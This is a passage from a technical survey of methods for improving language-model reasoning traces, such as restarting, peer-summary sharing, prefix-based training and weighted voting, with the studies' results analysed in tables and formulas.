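Strong models have less to gain from restarts because more of their traces are already right, and restarting a right trace can only hurt. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 traces right, and the helper restarts 10 of those and 11 of the 20 wrong ones. If 17% of the restarted wrong traces then succeed, which is close to the best rate in the cut-point test, the model gains about two right answers. If 80% of the restarted right traces succeed again, it loses two, which cancels the gain. At the same restart rates, a model that gets half its traces right, and succeeds again on half of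 the right traces that are restarted, would gain about 1.6 points.

The helper also has more trouble finding errors in strong models. It detected traps in 98.9% of test traces from the 4-billion-parameter model but only 55.6% of those from gpt-oss-120b. Its predictions of the chance of escape correlated at just 0.34 with the measured values.

Leaving some traces alone was important. Restarting every gpt-oss-20b trace with a detected trap gave an average accuracy of 69.1% over four benchmarks, compared with 71.5% for plain sampling and 73.9% for the full method. Cutting at a fixed 75% of the trace gave 73.1%, so for this model the exact place of the cut seems to matter less than the decision whether to cut. The choice among a higher temperature, an instruction to rethink and a switch to another language had no consistent effect.

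Restarting would take less computation if the helper could find the trap before the model finished the trace. When the helper read only the first 20% of a trace, it was better than chance at telling traces with traps from those without. But TAAR's accuracy with the 4-billion-parameter model then averaged 54.1%, almost the same as the 54.0% from plain sampling. For gpt-oss-20b, about half the gain remained.

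### Letting traces read each other's summaries

Selection and restarting both need another model to judge the reasoning. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* has the reasoning model do this itself, using a method called Learning from Peers (LeaP) that runs several traces for the same question in parallel. Every few thousand tokens, each trace pauses for the model to summarise its findings in at most 256 tokens, and the program inserts summaries from two or four other traces before the trace resumes.

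Luo and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the summaries:

- Clustered routing picks the summaries most similar to the trace's own.
- Dispersed routing picks the least similar ones, in the hope that a different approach will expose a mistake.
- Hybrid routing picks half of each.

They measure the similarity of summaries $s_i$ and $s_j$ by

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{D(s_i, s_j)}{\max(|s_i|, |s_j|)}$$

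where $D$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of a summary. The formula compares spelling, not meaning, so two summaries that state the same result in different words count as dissimilar. With four summaries per exchange, QwQ-32B's average over four benchmarks rose from 67.4% to 72.0% with dispersed routing, 71.0% with hybrid or clustered routing, and 71.8% when the program chose summaries at random. A simple random choice therefore works about as well as any of the rules.

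For the 14-billion-parameter model, LeaP reduced the drop from bad openings from 19.88 points to 7.81. This seems to show that sharing reduces the model's dependence on its opening, but LeaP raised accuracy by about the same amount wherever the trace began:

| Start of the trace | Without LeaP (%) | With LeaP (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, all of AIME 2024 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 12.8 |
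| First 30% of wrong responses, ten questions | 28.8 | 41.9 | 13.1 |
| First 15% of right responses, ten questions | 74.4 | 87.5 | 13.1 |

If both drops are measured from the model's ordinary score, this general gain is enough to explain the 12-point improvement. LeaP helps after a bad opening, but these results don't show that it helps more there than it does otherwise. The second row does show that sharing can help when every trace has started badly.

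Luo and colleagues attribute the gains to verification, because the model can check a peer's result instead of finding it alone. One of their examples continues from the bad opening on the rhombus problem, where the ordinary trace answered 80. With LeaP, the model receives a summary that derives the right answer, 480, detects the conflict with its own work and adopts the summary's answer. The excerpt mostly repeats the peer's argument, so it is hard to tell whether the model checked the argument or copied it. A tester could replace the right summary with a wrong one that is just as confidently worded and count how often the model accepts it.

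### Comparing shared traces with a vote

A trace that receives summaries from its peers already draws on several attempts, so comparing it with a single plain trace favours LeaP. A majority vote over the same number of plain traces is a fairer comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent for dispersed routing with four summaries. The votes use 32 traces on AIME and 8 on GPQA Diamond.

| Model and benchmark | One plain trace | Vote, plain traces | One LeaP trace | Vote, LeaP traces |
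|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, AIME 2024 | 64.5 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 83.3 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, AIME 2025 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 54.2 | 60.0 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, GPQA Diamond | 53.5 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.6 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 86.7 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 68.1 | 76.7 | 71.7 | 76.7 |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA Diamond | 58.0 | 60.6 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

When both methods use voting, LeaP's gain is at most one question on each AIME set. The gain is larger on GPQA Diamond, at 3.0 to 4.5 points. LeaP may help most on tasks such as proofs or open-ended writing, where a program can't count matching answers, but Luo and colleagues didn't test it on these.

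The traces affect each other mainly early on. For QwQ-32B, peer summaries changed the direction of a trace in 13% of cases after 4,000 tokens, 18% after 8,000 and 6% after 24,000. A single exchange after 4,000 tokens raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 to about 68%, compared with 77% for repeated exchanges. Using more than four summaries did not help.

Some traces do not use the exchange properly. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model sometimes omitted part of its reasoning from its summaries. QwQ-32B once generated the conclusion that it was working alone and did not use its peers' input. To help smaller models, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a series called LeaP-T on correct LeaP traces from a 32-billion-parameter model. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over three mathematics benchmarks from 48.0% to 49.9%, but the 14-billion-parameter model's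 average barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on traces from the same teacher helped neither model.

Sharing summaries also makes agreement in a vote weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the traces are no longer independent.

### Training a model to use separate paths

In ParaThinker, the model generates each reasoning path without access to the others. Special tokens start each path in a different way. When one path finishes, the program stops them all, and the model writes a final answer using all of the paths. Wen and colleagues trained it by fine-tuning distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 6,200 problems, each with several solutions.

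With eight paths of up to 16,000 tokens, the smaller model averaged 63.2% over four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for a majority vote over eight traces from the original model. The larger model averaged 77.0%, compared with 76.4% for voting. The paper reports average advantages over voting of 4.3 and 2.0 points, but those averages include results with two paths, where a vote can only pick at random when the answers differ.

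Wen and colleagues also show how the best number of paths depends on the budget. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 in percent. The one-path column shows the original model's results.

| Total token budget | 1 path | 2 paths | 4 paths | 8 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| 16,000 | 26.1 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 22.3 |
| 32,000 | 28.3 | 34.8 | 38.1 | 35.0 |
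| 64,000 | 27.1 | 35.8 | 43.3 | 41.5 |
| 128,000 | 27.4 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 48.1 |

When eight paths share a budget of 8,000 tokens, each gets only 1,000, which is too few for most of them to make useful progress. Extra paths help once each has enough tokens to develop. The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 paths in parallel in less than twice the time it took to write one.

Newer work tries to reduce repetition between paths. *OPE* (2026) argues that independently sampled paths tend to contain the same information, which limits the value of adding more, so it trains the model to explore from different outlines. *Share More, Search Less* (2026) makes a similar argument for sharing intermediate findings, so that paths don't repeat the same conclusions and dead ends. *LaneRoPE* (2026) gives each path access to the others' text during generation, after a short stage of fine-tuning. Sharing more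 between paths reduces repeated work but also makes it easier for an early mistake to spread.

### Choosing a method for a fixed budget

Suppose a tester has 185,000 tokens per question and a full trace takes 12,000. One option is to write 15 plain traces and take a vote, which costs 180,000 tokens. The other is to write 64 openings of 512 tokens and finish the best 13, which costs

$$13 \times 12{,}000 + 51 \times 512 = 182{,}112$$

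Selection therefore reduces the number of votes by about two. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the reward model identifies openings that lead to right answers. In the earlier question, two equally common kinds of opening have success rates of 75% and 45%. If there is only one possible wrong answer, a majority vote over 15 plain traces is right 79% of the time. The table shows the result for 13 selected traces.

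| Share of selected openings that are strong | Success rate per trace | Vote of 13 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the reward model prefers weak openings) | 54% | 62% |
| 50% (no better than chance) | 60% | 77% |
| 70% | 66% | 89% |
| 100% | 75% | 98% |

Selection matches a plain vote when about 52% of the selected openings are strong, so the reward model only has to be slightly better than chance. But a reward model that scores polished writing higher than sound reasoning could do worse than chance, and then a plain vote is much better.

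The calculation also assumes that openings already differ a lot in success rate after 512 tokens, which is only about 4% of the trace. If their success rates were 62% and 58%, even a perfect reward model would raise the vote's accuracy from 79% to 81%. Longer openings would show larger differences, but each additional 512 tokens generated for each discarded opening would leave room for about two fewer votes.

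A tester with enough old traces can check both assumptions without generating new ones. For each question, they score the first 512 tokens of every trace and compare the final accuracy of the top-scoring quarter with that of all the traces. Comparing within each question matters because a reward model can otherwise look accurate just by giving higher scores to easy questions. If the top quarter is clearly more accurate, selection is a better use of the tokens than a plain vote; otherwise, the plain vote is better.

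## Training models to start better and to recover

Selection, restarts and shared summaries make every question more expensive. Training costs a lot once, and afterwards the model answers in the ordinary way. The right training data depends on the aim:

- **Better openings** require openings labelled by how often they lead to a right answer. In the marble problem, "Tom has whatever Maya doesn't have" should become more likely and "Altogether means we add" less likely.
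- **Recovery** requires traces that start badly and end well, such as one that begins with "Altogether means we add" and still reaches 6.
- **Less reliance on surface features** requires problems in which the usual cue is missing or points to the wrong method, such as one where "altogether" goes with subtraction.

Success at one aim doesn't guarantee success at the others. A model that nearly always starts well gets little practice in recovering from bad starts, and a model that recovers well may still take the word "altogether" as a cue to add before it corrects itself.

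### Rewarding good openings

Sun and colleagues followed up their beginning lock-in experiment with a training method called Progressive Prefix-token Policy Optimization (PPPO). It is a form of RLVR that changes only how the model starts:

1. The model writes eight full responses to a question.
2. The program keeps the first 15% of the tokens of each response as a prefix.
3. The model writes eight continuations of each prefix.
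4. Each prefix earns one point for every right answer among its eight continuations and the original response, so its reward is between 0 and 9.
5. Training makes the tokens of above-average prefixes more probable and those of below-average prefixes less probable. It ignores all later tokens.
6. When accuracy on a separate set of questions stops improving, the program lengthens the prefix by 5 percentage points, up to 35%.

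The size of the push in step 5 depends on the advantage, which compares the reward $R_i$ of prefix $i$ with the rewards of all eight:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

GRPO, a standard RLVR method, uses the same formula but gives each full response a single reward and applies the result to every token in that response. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO. The table compares these methods on Qwen3-4B. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over 32 attempts per question. AMC is another mathematics competition.

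| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 35.4 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 57.0 |
| GRPO | 52.1 | 37.7 | 88.4 | 76.8 | 46.8 | 60.4 |
| DAPO | 56.5 | 42.1 | 92.3 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| DAPO on the 20% most uncertain tokens | 56.3 | 42.1 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 49.2 | 64.4 |
| PPPO | 63.5 | 53.4 | 94.6 | 83.1 | 52.1 | 69.3 |

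The paper's abstract reports an 18.02% improvement using 26.17% of the training tokens. The improvement is in percentage points, measured against the untrained model on AIME 2025. The gain over DAPO is 11.4 points on that benchmark and 5.0 on average.

The 26.17% is the share of tokens used in the updates, and PPPO still has to generate the rest. For each question, it generates eight full responses and 64 continuations. With a 15% prefix, that is about as much text as 62 full responses, if the continuations are as long as the text they replace. The other methods generate 64 full responses.

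PPPO's advantage seems to depend heavily on its more reliable reward. When Sun and colleagues judged each prefix by eight continuations, average accuracy was 69.4%, but with only one it fell to 60.5%, below ordinary DAPO. Updating fewer tokens doesn't explain the advantage by itself, since DAPO did no better when it used only 20% of them.

The earlier example suggests why. Its two openings had values of 0.88 and 0.32, which have a standard deviation of 0.28. Judging each opening by a single right or wrong answer adds noise of about 0.40, which hides much of the difference between them. Averaging nine answers reduces the noise to 0.13.

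These results don't show that the opening is the best part of the trace to train. Testing this would require using several continuations to reward a section from the middle of the trace and comparing the gains.

Shorter traces may also explain some of the improvement. Sun and colleagues set a maximum response length of 10,240 tokens for all methods, and PPPO produced the shortest responses, with reductions of up to 18.35%. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B's traces for AIME 2024 averaged about 12,000 tokens. If the 10,240-token limit applied during testing, many traces would have ended before reaching an answer, and a method that shortened them would have scored higher even without better reasoning. Repeating the test with a limit of 32,000 tokens would show whether this happened.

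Giving the openings to another model provides more direct evidence that they improved. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct continued from prefixes that Qwen3-4B wrote before and after PPPO. The prefixes from before PPPO helped only slightly and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, while those from after raised accuracy by up to 9.04% (probably percentage points). Qwen2.5's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the text of the prefixes. But a shorter trace may get further into the solution in its first 15%, and prefixes from a DAPO-trained model might help as much.

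### Training on the first few tokens

Ji and colleagues, who argued that most errors come late in a response, also train on openings, but their method doesn't check whether an opening works. In this method, called unsupervised prefix fine-tuning, the model writes the start of one response to each question and then trains on it. This prefix is 8 tokens long for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 32 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 128 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The prompt includes an added instruction to give only the first step. For 10% of the questions (30% in the smallest dataset), the model trains on a full response so that it can still finish one.

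The distilled model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 57.2% to 61.6% after training on prefixes for 100,000 hard questions. Training on full, unchecked responses to the same questions lowered it to 56.4%. On another dataset, prefix training matched or slightly beat a method that samples 16 responses and keeps a correct one. For the Qwen model, both methods averaged 52.6%, but prefix training required generating 0.6 million tokens, compared with 51.7 million for the other method.

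It is unclear why this works, because the training text contains no information about which openings succeed. If the prefixes follow the model's own probabilities $P(b)$, then at the start of training the average push on the weights is zero:

$$\sum_b P(b)\,\nabla \log P(b) = \nabla \sum_b P(b) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Any systematic change has to come from something else, possibly the added instruction or sampling at a temperature below 1. Low-temperature sampling makes common openings even more common in the training data than in the model's ordinary output. In either case, the method would mainly strengthen the model's existing habits.

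The improvement is also uncertain. Ji and colleagues tested each model once per question, always choosing the most likely token. The distilled model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 40% to 50%. That is a difference of three questions, but it accounts for more than half of the gain in the model's average score. Its GPQA score rose from 13.1% to 15.7%, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* reports 46.9% on GPQA Diamond for a model of the same size and origin. The low scores suggest that many answers were in a form the scoring program didn't recognise, so some of the gain could come from clearer formatting.

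### Practising on failed openings

Kim and colleagues' method, failure-prefix conditioning, gives the model a bad opening and trains only the continuation, whereas PPPO trains the opening.

The method began as a way to reuse questions that a model has almost mastered. If the model solves a question 99% of the time, all 16 responses in a training group are right in 85% of cases. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. More generally, the weight of a question with success rate $p$ is

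$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is 0.10 for a success rate of 99% and reaches its maximum of 0.50 at a success rate of 50%. A failed opening can turn an easy question into one that the model solves about half the time:

1. Sample 128 responses to each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, and keep the 2,147 questions with 121 to 127 right answers.
2. Take one wrong response to each, and cut it at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length.
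3. Write 32 continuations from each cut, and keep the prefix whose success rate is closest to 50%.
4. Put that prefix inside the thinking section, and train the model by RLVR to reach the right answer from there.

The model was the same 1.5-billion-parameter one used in the fixed-prefix test. Its average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary RLVR on the same questions gave 40.7%, so the gain came from the prefixes. Training on new questions of medium difficulty gave 44.0%, or 44.4% with a longer token limit.

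Cutting every failed response at half its length gave 44.3%, almost as much as choosing each cut separately. It also avoids the third step, which used 1.94 billion tokens. Adding the questions the model had not yet mastered lowered the result to 42.3%. A second round with new failures from the trained model raised the result from 44.5% to 45.0%.

### Better recovery, less use of good openings

Kim and colleagues then gave five versions of the model the start of their own wrong responses to 131 MATH-500 questions. Accuracy fell for every version as the prefix grew from 10% to 90% of the response, but more slowly for the two versions trained on failed openings. The table shows percent accuracy when the versions were given the first 30% of a response. The last column is the sum of the drop in accuracy after wrong openings and the gain after right ones, which estimates how much of the variance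 in outcomes the opening accounts for.

| Training | From scratch | After a wrong response's opening | After a right response's opening | Settled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 | 32 |
| Ordinary RLVR, nearly mastered questions | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 | 30 |
| Ordinary RLVR, medium questions | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 | 36 |
| Failed openings, cut chosen for 50% success | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 | 19 |
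| Failed openings, cut at half length | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 | 16 |

Training on failed openings reduced the drop from 12.0 points to 6.5 or 3.3. The reduction to 6.5 is close to the smallest that 131 questions can reliably detect, while the reduction to 3.3 is clearer.

In both versions, the same training reduced the benefit of a good opening by about 8 points, from 20 to about 12. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, but the loss was close to or larger than the improvement after a bad opening. The drop there shrank by 8.7 points with cuts at half length and by 5.5 with chosen cuts. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid because, at a given success rate, the drop and the benefit depend on the same variance.

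The test also doesn't show how much the model's ability to recover improved, because each version continued from its own failures, and training may have changed those failures. If the trained model's wrong responses start better, it will be more accurate when continuing from them even if it is no better at correcting a given mistake. Giving all five versions the same prefixes would separate these effects.

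A model can also become more accurate without depending less on its opening. The version trained on medium questions did almost as well from scratch as the two trained on failed openings, but its drop was the largest, at 16.9 points.

### Why constant doubt doesn't help

A model could get a perfect score on a recovery test by ignoring everything it has written and starting again. Its openings would then neither hurt nor help it, and it would solve no more questions than before. To revise usefully, a model has to abandon weak openings and keep strong ones.

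The example with two equally common openings shows the difference. The first model below is the original, the second always starts again, and the third has learned to recover some traces that begin with the weak opening without losing any that begin with the strong one.

| | Original | Always starts again | Revises selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the strong opening | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
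| Value of the weak opening | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy from scratch | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| Accuracy after wrong-response openings | 40% | 60% | 57% |
| Accuracy after right-response openings | 73% | 60% | 74% |

The model that always starts again scores highest on a test that uses only openings from wrong responses, even though its accuracy from scratch does not improve and it uses more tokens. Developers should therefore report all three accuracies.

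By this standard, the models trained on failed openings fall between the two revised models in the table. Compared with the original, the version with chosen cuts gained 8.6 points after wrong openings and 3.1 from scratch, but lost 4.8 after right openings. The training helped, but it also made the model somewhat more likely to abandon an opening regardless of whether it was right.

One possible cause is that every prefix in the training data came from a failed response, so the model had little to gain from relying on any of them. Mixing in correct prefixes might help, if the questions are hard enough that the model still fails about half the time. Kim and colleagues describe other methods that start the model from correct partial solutions to hard problems, but didn't combine the two approaches.

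### Replacing the story with symbols

To reduce reliance on surface features, a developer can remove them from the training data. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, have GPT-4o-mini find the events in each training problem and replace them with symbols. The program then assigns a random capital letter to each symbol, so that no letter can become a new cue. This is a shortened version of one of their examples, with letters filled in:

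| Ordinary training text | Altered training text |
|---|---|
| The husband affects his wife and the alarm clock, and the wife affects the clock. | K affects B and R, and B affects R. |
| If the husband doesn't set the alarm, it rings with probability 42%. | If K = 0, then R = 1 with probability 42%. |
| If he sets it, it rings with probability 51%. | If K = 1, then R = 1 with probability 51%. |
| Does his setting it make it more likely to ring? | Does K = 1 make R = 1 more likely? |

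In both versions, 0.51 − 0.42 = 0.09, so the answer is yes. A model can also get this answer from the ordinary text because it knows what alarm clocks do, but with the altered text it has to use the numbers.

Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, each with two possible answers. All the training problems agreed with common sense. They then tested the model on problems that agree with common sense, problems that contradict it, and problems with invented words. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model wrote out its reasoning.

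| Training data | Agrees with common sense | Contradicts common sense | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems, ordinary text | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| 100 problems, altered text | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| 90% of the dataset, ordinary text | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| 90% of the dataset, altered text | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 |

Adding more ordinary data barely reduced the reliance on common sense, while the altered data raised accuracy on the contradictory problems by 19 points when the dataset was large. With only 100 problems, the altered data also lowered accuracy on familiar problems by 12 points. Gui and Ji say such losses are consistently within 3%, which is true of the larger dataset but not of the 100-problem one.

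On CLadder, a set of causal questions like the one about the alarm, there was little shortcut to remove. After training on most of the dataset in ordinary text, the model scored 95.4% on familiar stories and 95.7% on contradictory ones, compared with 93.1% and 94.6% after training on the altered text. With only 100 training problems, the altered text raised accuracy on contradictory stories from 68.9% to 78.0%. Accuracy on familiar stories rose by about as much, so the improvement probably came from simpler text rather than from removing a shortcut.

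The main limitation is that GPT-4o-mini also rewrites the test questions. The 3-billion-parameter model never receives the misleading story, so the results show that the whole system resists the shortcut, but not that the model itself has learned to ignore it. Testing the model alone would require giving it the contradictory problems in their original wording.

Replacing events also removes only some surface features. The marble problem would become "K and B have 15 R altogether", which keeps the misleading word "altogether". A developer has to know which cue causes the errors before removing it.

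### Teaching a small model to correct its teacher's mistakes

A small model trained on a larger model's traces can also pick up shortcuts from them. If a trace doesn't support its answer, the small model may learn to predict the answer from the question alone. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes CoPeD, a method meant to prevent this. The larger model, GPT-3.5, writes a right and a wrong explanation for each question, and the small model learns two tasks.

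For the marble problem, the training data would look like this:

| Task | What the student sees | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | The question | "Tom has the rest, so 15 − 9 = 6", a statement that the reasoning is right, and the answer 6 |
| Correcting | The question, "Altogether means 15 + 9 = 24", and a statement that the reasoning is wrong | "Tom has the rest, so 15 − 9 = 6" |

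CoPeD also gives more weight to examples in which the explanation supports the answer. It estimates this from two losses, $L_r$ for the explanation and $L_a$ for the answer, where a high loss means that the student finds the text hard to predict. The weight falls as this quantity rises:

$$L_r + L_a + |L_r - L_a| = 2\max(L_r, L_a)$$

The formula therefore depends only on whichever part is harder for the student. An answer that is easy to predict from a shortcut also has a low loss, so the weighting can't distinguish a well-supported answer from an easily guessed one.

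Xie and colleagues trained student models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, and tested them on unseen questions from it and on four other benchmarks. The table compares CoPeD's scores, in percent, with those of ordinary distillation and CasCoD, an earlier method that trains the explanation and the answer in separate stages.

| Student and method | Same benchmark as training | Average of the four others |
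|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, ordinary distillation | 58.5 | 40.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B, CasCoD | 60.2 | 47.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, CoPeD | 69.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary distillation | 72.5 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B, CasCoD | 70.5 | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CoPeD | 75.2 | 57.7 |

CoPeD clearly beat ordinary distillation on the unfamiliar benchmarks, but it beat CasCoD only slightly with one student model and did worse than CasCoD with the other. These benchmarks contain different questions rather than reworded training questions, so a higher score could come from better general reasoning and doesn't show that the student relies less on a particular shortcut.

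Language-model judges found that the student's explanation supported its answer in 81.2% of cases with CoPeD and 74.2% with ordinary distillation. This suggests a closer link between the steps and the answer with CoPeD, though the judges didn't test whether changing the steps would change the answer.

The correction task is also easier than real recovery, because the input states that the reasoning is wrong. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the student still struggles to judge whether its own reasoning is correct. Failure-prefix conditioning doesn't tell the model that the prefix is wrong, so the model has to decide whether to continue or backtrack.

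### What the five studies measured

| Method | Model sizes (parameters) | Training and test material | Main evidence for its aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPPO | 1.7 to 8 billion | Mathematics; tested on mathematics and science | Openings helped a second model |
| Prefix fine-tuning | 7 and 8 billion | Mostly mathematics; tested on mathematics and science | Final accuracy only |
| Failure-prefix conditioning | 1.5 billion | Mathematics in both | Smaller drop after failed openings |
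| Causality-aware post-training | 3 billion | Logic and causal questions; tested on altered versions | Higher accuracy on contradictory stories, after rewriting |
| CoPeD | 1.1 to 13 billion | 27 mixed tasks; tested on these and four other benchmarks | Final accuracy and judged explanations |

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026. None of the five studies measured both recovery from bad openings and reliance on surface features, so they don't show whether training to improve one could make the other worse. On the altered puzzles of Jang and colleagues, reasoning models often accounted for the unusual condition early in the trace but later reverted to the familiar problem. A model trained to distrust its openings might abandon a correct reading even more readily.

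The opposite effect is also possible. If a shortcut causes some of the failures that failure-prefix conditioning collects, the model will practise recovering from that shortcut. This requires training questions on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer, since otherwise no failed trace will contain it.

A developer could test both possibilities by training a model on failed openings and measuring its accuracy before and after training in four conditions: from scratch, after a planted error, after a correct opening, and on problems where a small change makes the familiar method wrong. If accuracy rose after planted errors but fell on the changed problems, the model would have become better at recovering from mistakes but also more likely to revert to familiar problems. Comparing it with a control model trained for as long on ordinary questions of medium difficulty would show whether the failed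 openings caused the change.

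## Judging how far a multi-step answer can be trusted

The earlier calculation for accumulating token errors also applies to whole steps. If each step is right with probability $p$ and a single mistake ruins the answer, a 100-step answer at $p = 0.99$ is correct with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$:

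$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step completes 69 steps without an error half the time, and at 99.9% it can complete 693 steps at the same rate. This gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer, so tests with short questions can make progress look slower than it is.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that models never correct themselves. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, because neither assumption holds in practice. If a model corrects 70% of its mistakes, only 0.3% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 74%.

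Errors also share causes. Suppose half of a set of tasks contain a misleading cue that gives the model a 2% error rate per step, and the model makes no mistakes on the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but the results differ from those of a model that makes 1% errors everywhere:

| | 1% errors in every task | 2% errors in half the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 37% | 57% |
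| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 90% | 75% |

Clustering makes a single attempt more likely to succeed here, but it makes repeated attempts less useful because they tend to fail on the same tasks. A user therefore can't judge from an average error rate how much a second attempt would help.

### When a vote picks the wrong answer

Suppose 60% of a model's traces for a question take a poor opening that succeeds 20% of the time, and the other 40% take openings that succeed 80% of the time. The share of right answers is

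$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.44$$

Whether majority voting picks the right answer depends on how the 56% of traces that are wrong are distributed. If they spread evenly over seven answers, each gets 8% and the right answer wins easily. If they all give the same answer, the right one usually loses, and adding traces makes this more likely. A vote would then be right 32% of the time with 15 traces, 11% with 101, and almost never with 1,001.

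This can happen even if the wrong traces don't all agree. Wrong answers from the poor opening make up 48% of all traces. If that opening contains a specific misreading of the question, such as "Altogether means we add" in the marble problem, those traces can all end in the same number and outnumber the 44% that reach the right answer.

Voting is less likely to correct a mistake caused by a misleading cue in the question, because every trace starts from the same wording. A user can collect votes from several versions of the question, for instance by replacing "altogether" with "between them" in some. Agreement across different wordings is better evidence than agreement among traces for a single wording, although rewording won't remove a mistake that doesn't depend on the wording.

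Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Diverse Responses with Prefix-Conditioned Supervised Fine-Tuning* that repeated samples from one prompt are often very alike, which limits the benefit of sampling more. They varied the input without rewording it by placing a line such as "random state: 48213" before the prompt, with a new number each time. This raised Qwen3-8B's score for distinct responses on a set of open-ended prompts from 1.04 to 3.41, and also raised the chance that at least one of several attempts at AIME and HMMT problems was right. Getting one right attempt is easier than getting the right answer to win a vote, and the added line does not remove any misleading words from the prompt.

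### Checking whether an answer comes back

A plain vote gives every trace the same weight, even if some would have ended differently on another run. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, give more weight to answers that come back when the model rewrites the end of the trace:

1. Generate a set of traces and record their answers.
2. Cut each trace after 75% of its tokens and have the model write the rest again.
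3. If both versions give the same answer, give that answer a weight of 1. If they differ, give each answer a smaller weight, which is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 depending on the variant.
4. Add up the weights and choose the answer with the highest total.

For example, if a trace for the marble problem ends in 6 both times, 6 gets a weight of 1. If it ends in 6 and then in 24, the strictest variant gives each number a weight of 1/8. Each pair takes about 1.25 times as much compute as a single trace.

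Iwase and colleagues tested five open reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-level science problems called FrontierScience-Olympiad. Right answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, but the difference varied widely:

| Model and benchmark | Right answers that came back | Wrong answers that came back |
|---|---|---|
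| gpt-oss-120b, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Nemotron3-30B, Brumo 2025 | 75.6% | 15.3% |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% |

Given a right and a wrong trace for the same question, the score typically ranked the right one higher about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. It beat the other signals in 15 of the 20 combinations.

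The paper's main result is that the weighted vote achieved 99% of the full accuracy gain from plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and up to 21 times fewer. The largest savings come from the last small improvement in accuracy. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, gpt-oss-120b scored 33.8% with one trace, and its plain vote levelled off at 50.0%. The plain vote needed 107,000 tokens to achieve 90% of that gain and 2.5 million to achieve 99%, a difference of only 1.5 percentage points in accuracy. The weighted vote needed about half as many tokens to reach 90% and about a twentieth as many to reach 99%.

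### When the wrong opening is stable

Prefix consistency keeps the opening, so a wrong answer that follows reliably from the opening will also recur. The effect is easiest to calculate if the cut comes just after the opening. In the table, the stable case is the voting example above, with all wrong traces from the poor opening ending in the same answer. In the unstable case, 40% of traces take an opening that leads to the correct answer 95% of the time. The rest take openings that lead to one common wrong answer 70% of the time and to various other wrong answers otherwise.

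| | Stable wrong opening | Unstable wrong opening |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with the right answer | 44% | 38% |
| Traces with the popular wrong answer | 48% | 42% |
| Pairs with the right answer twice | 28% | 36% |
| Pairs with the popular wrong answer twice | 38% | 29% |
| Plain vote picks | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| Weighted vote (strictest variant) picks | Wrong answer | Right answer |

The method corrects the vote in the unstable case but increases the wrong answer's margin in the stable case. Cutting later doesn't solve the problem, because the text the model keeps still contains the faulty opening.

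Iwase and colleagues acknowledge that their advantage shrinks when wrong answers are stable. They also prove that, with one right and one wrong answer, a large enough weighted vote finds the right one whenever its share of the original traces exceeds

$$\frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

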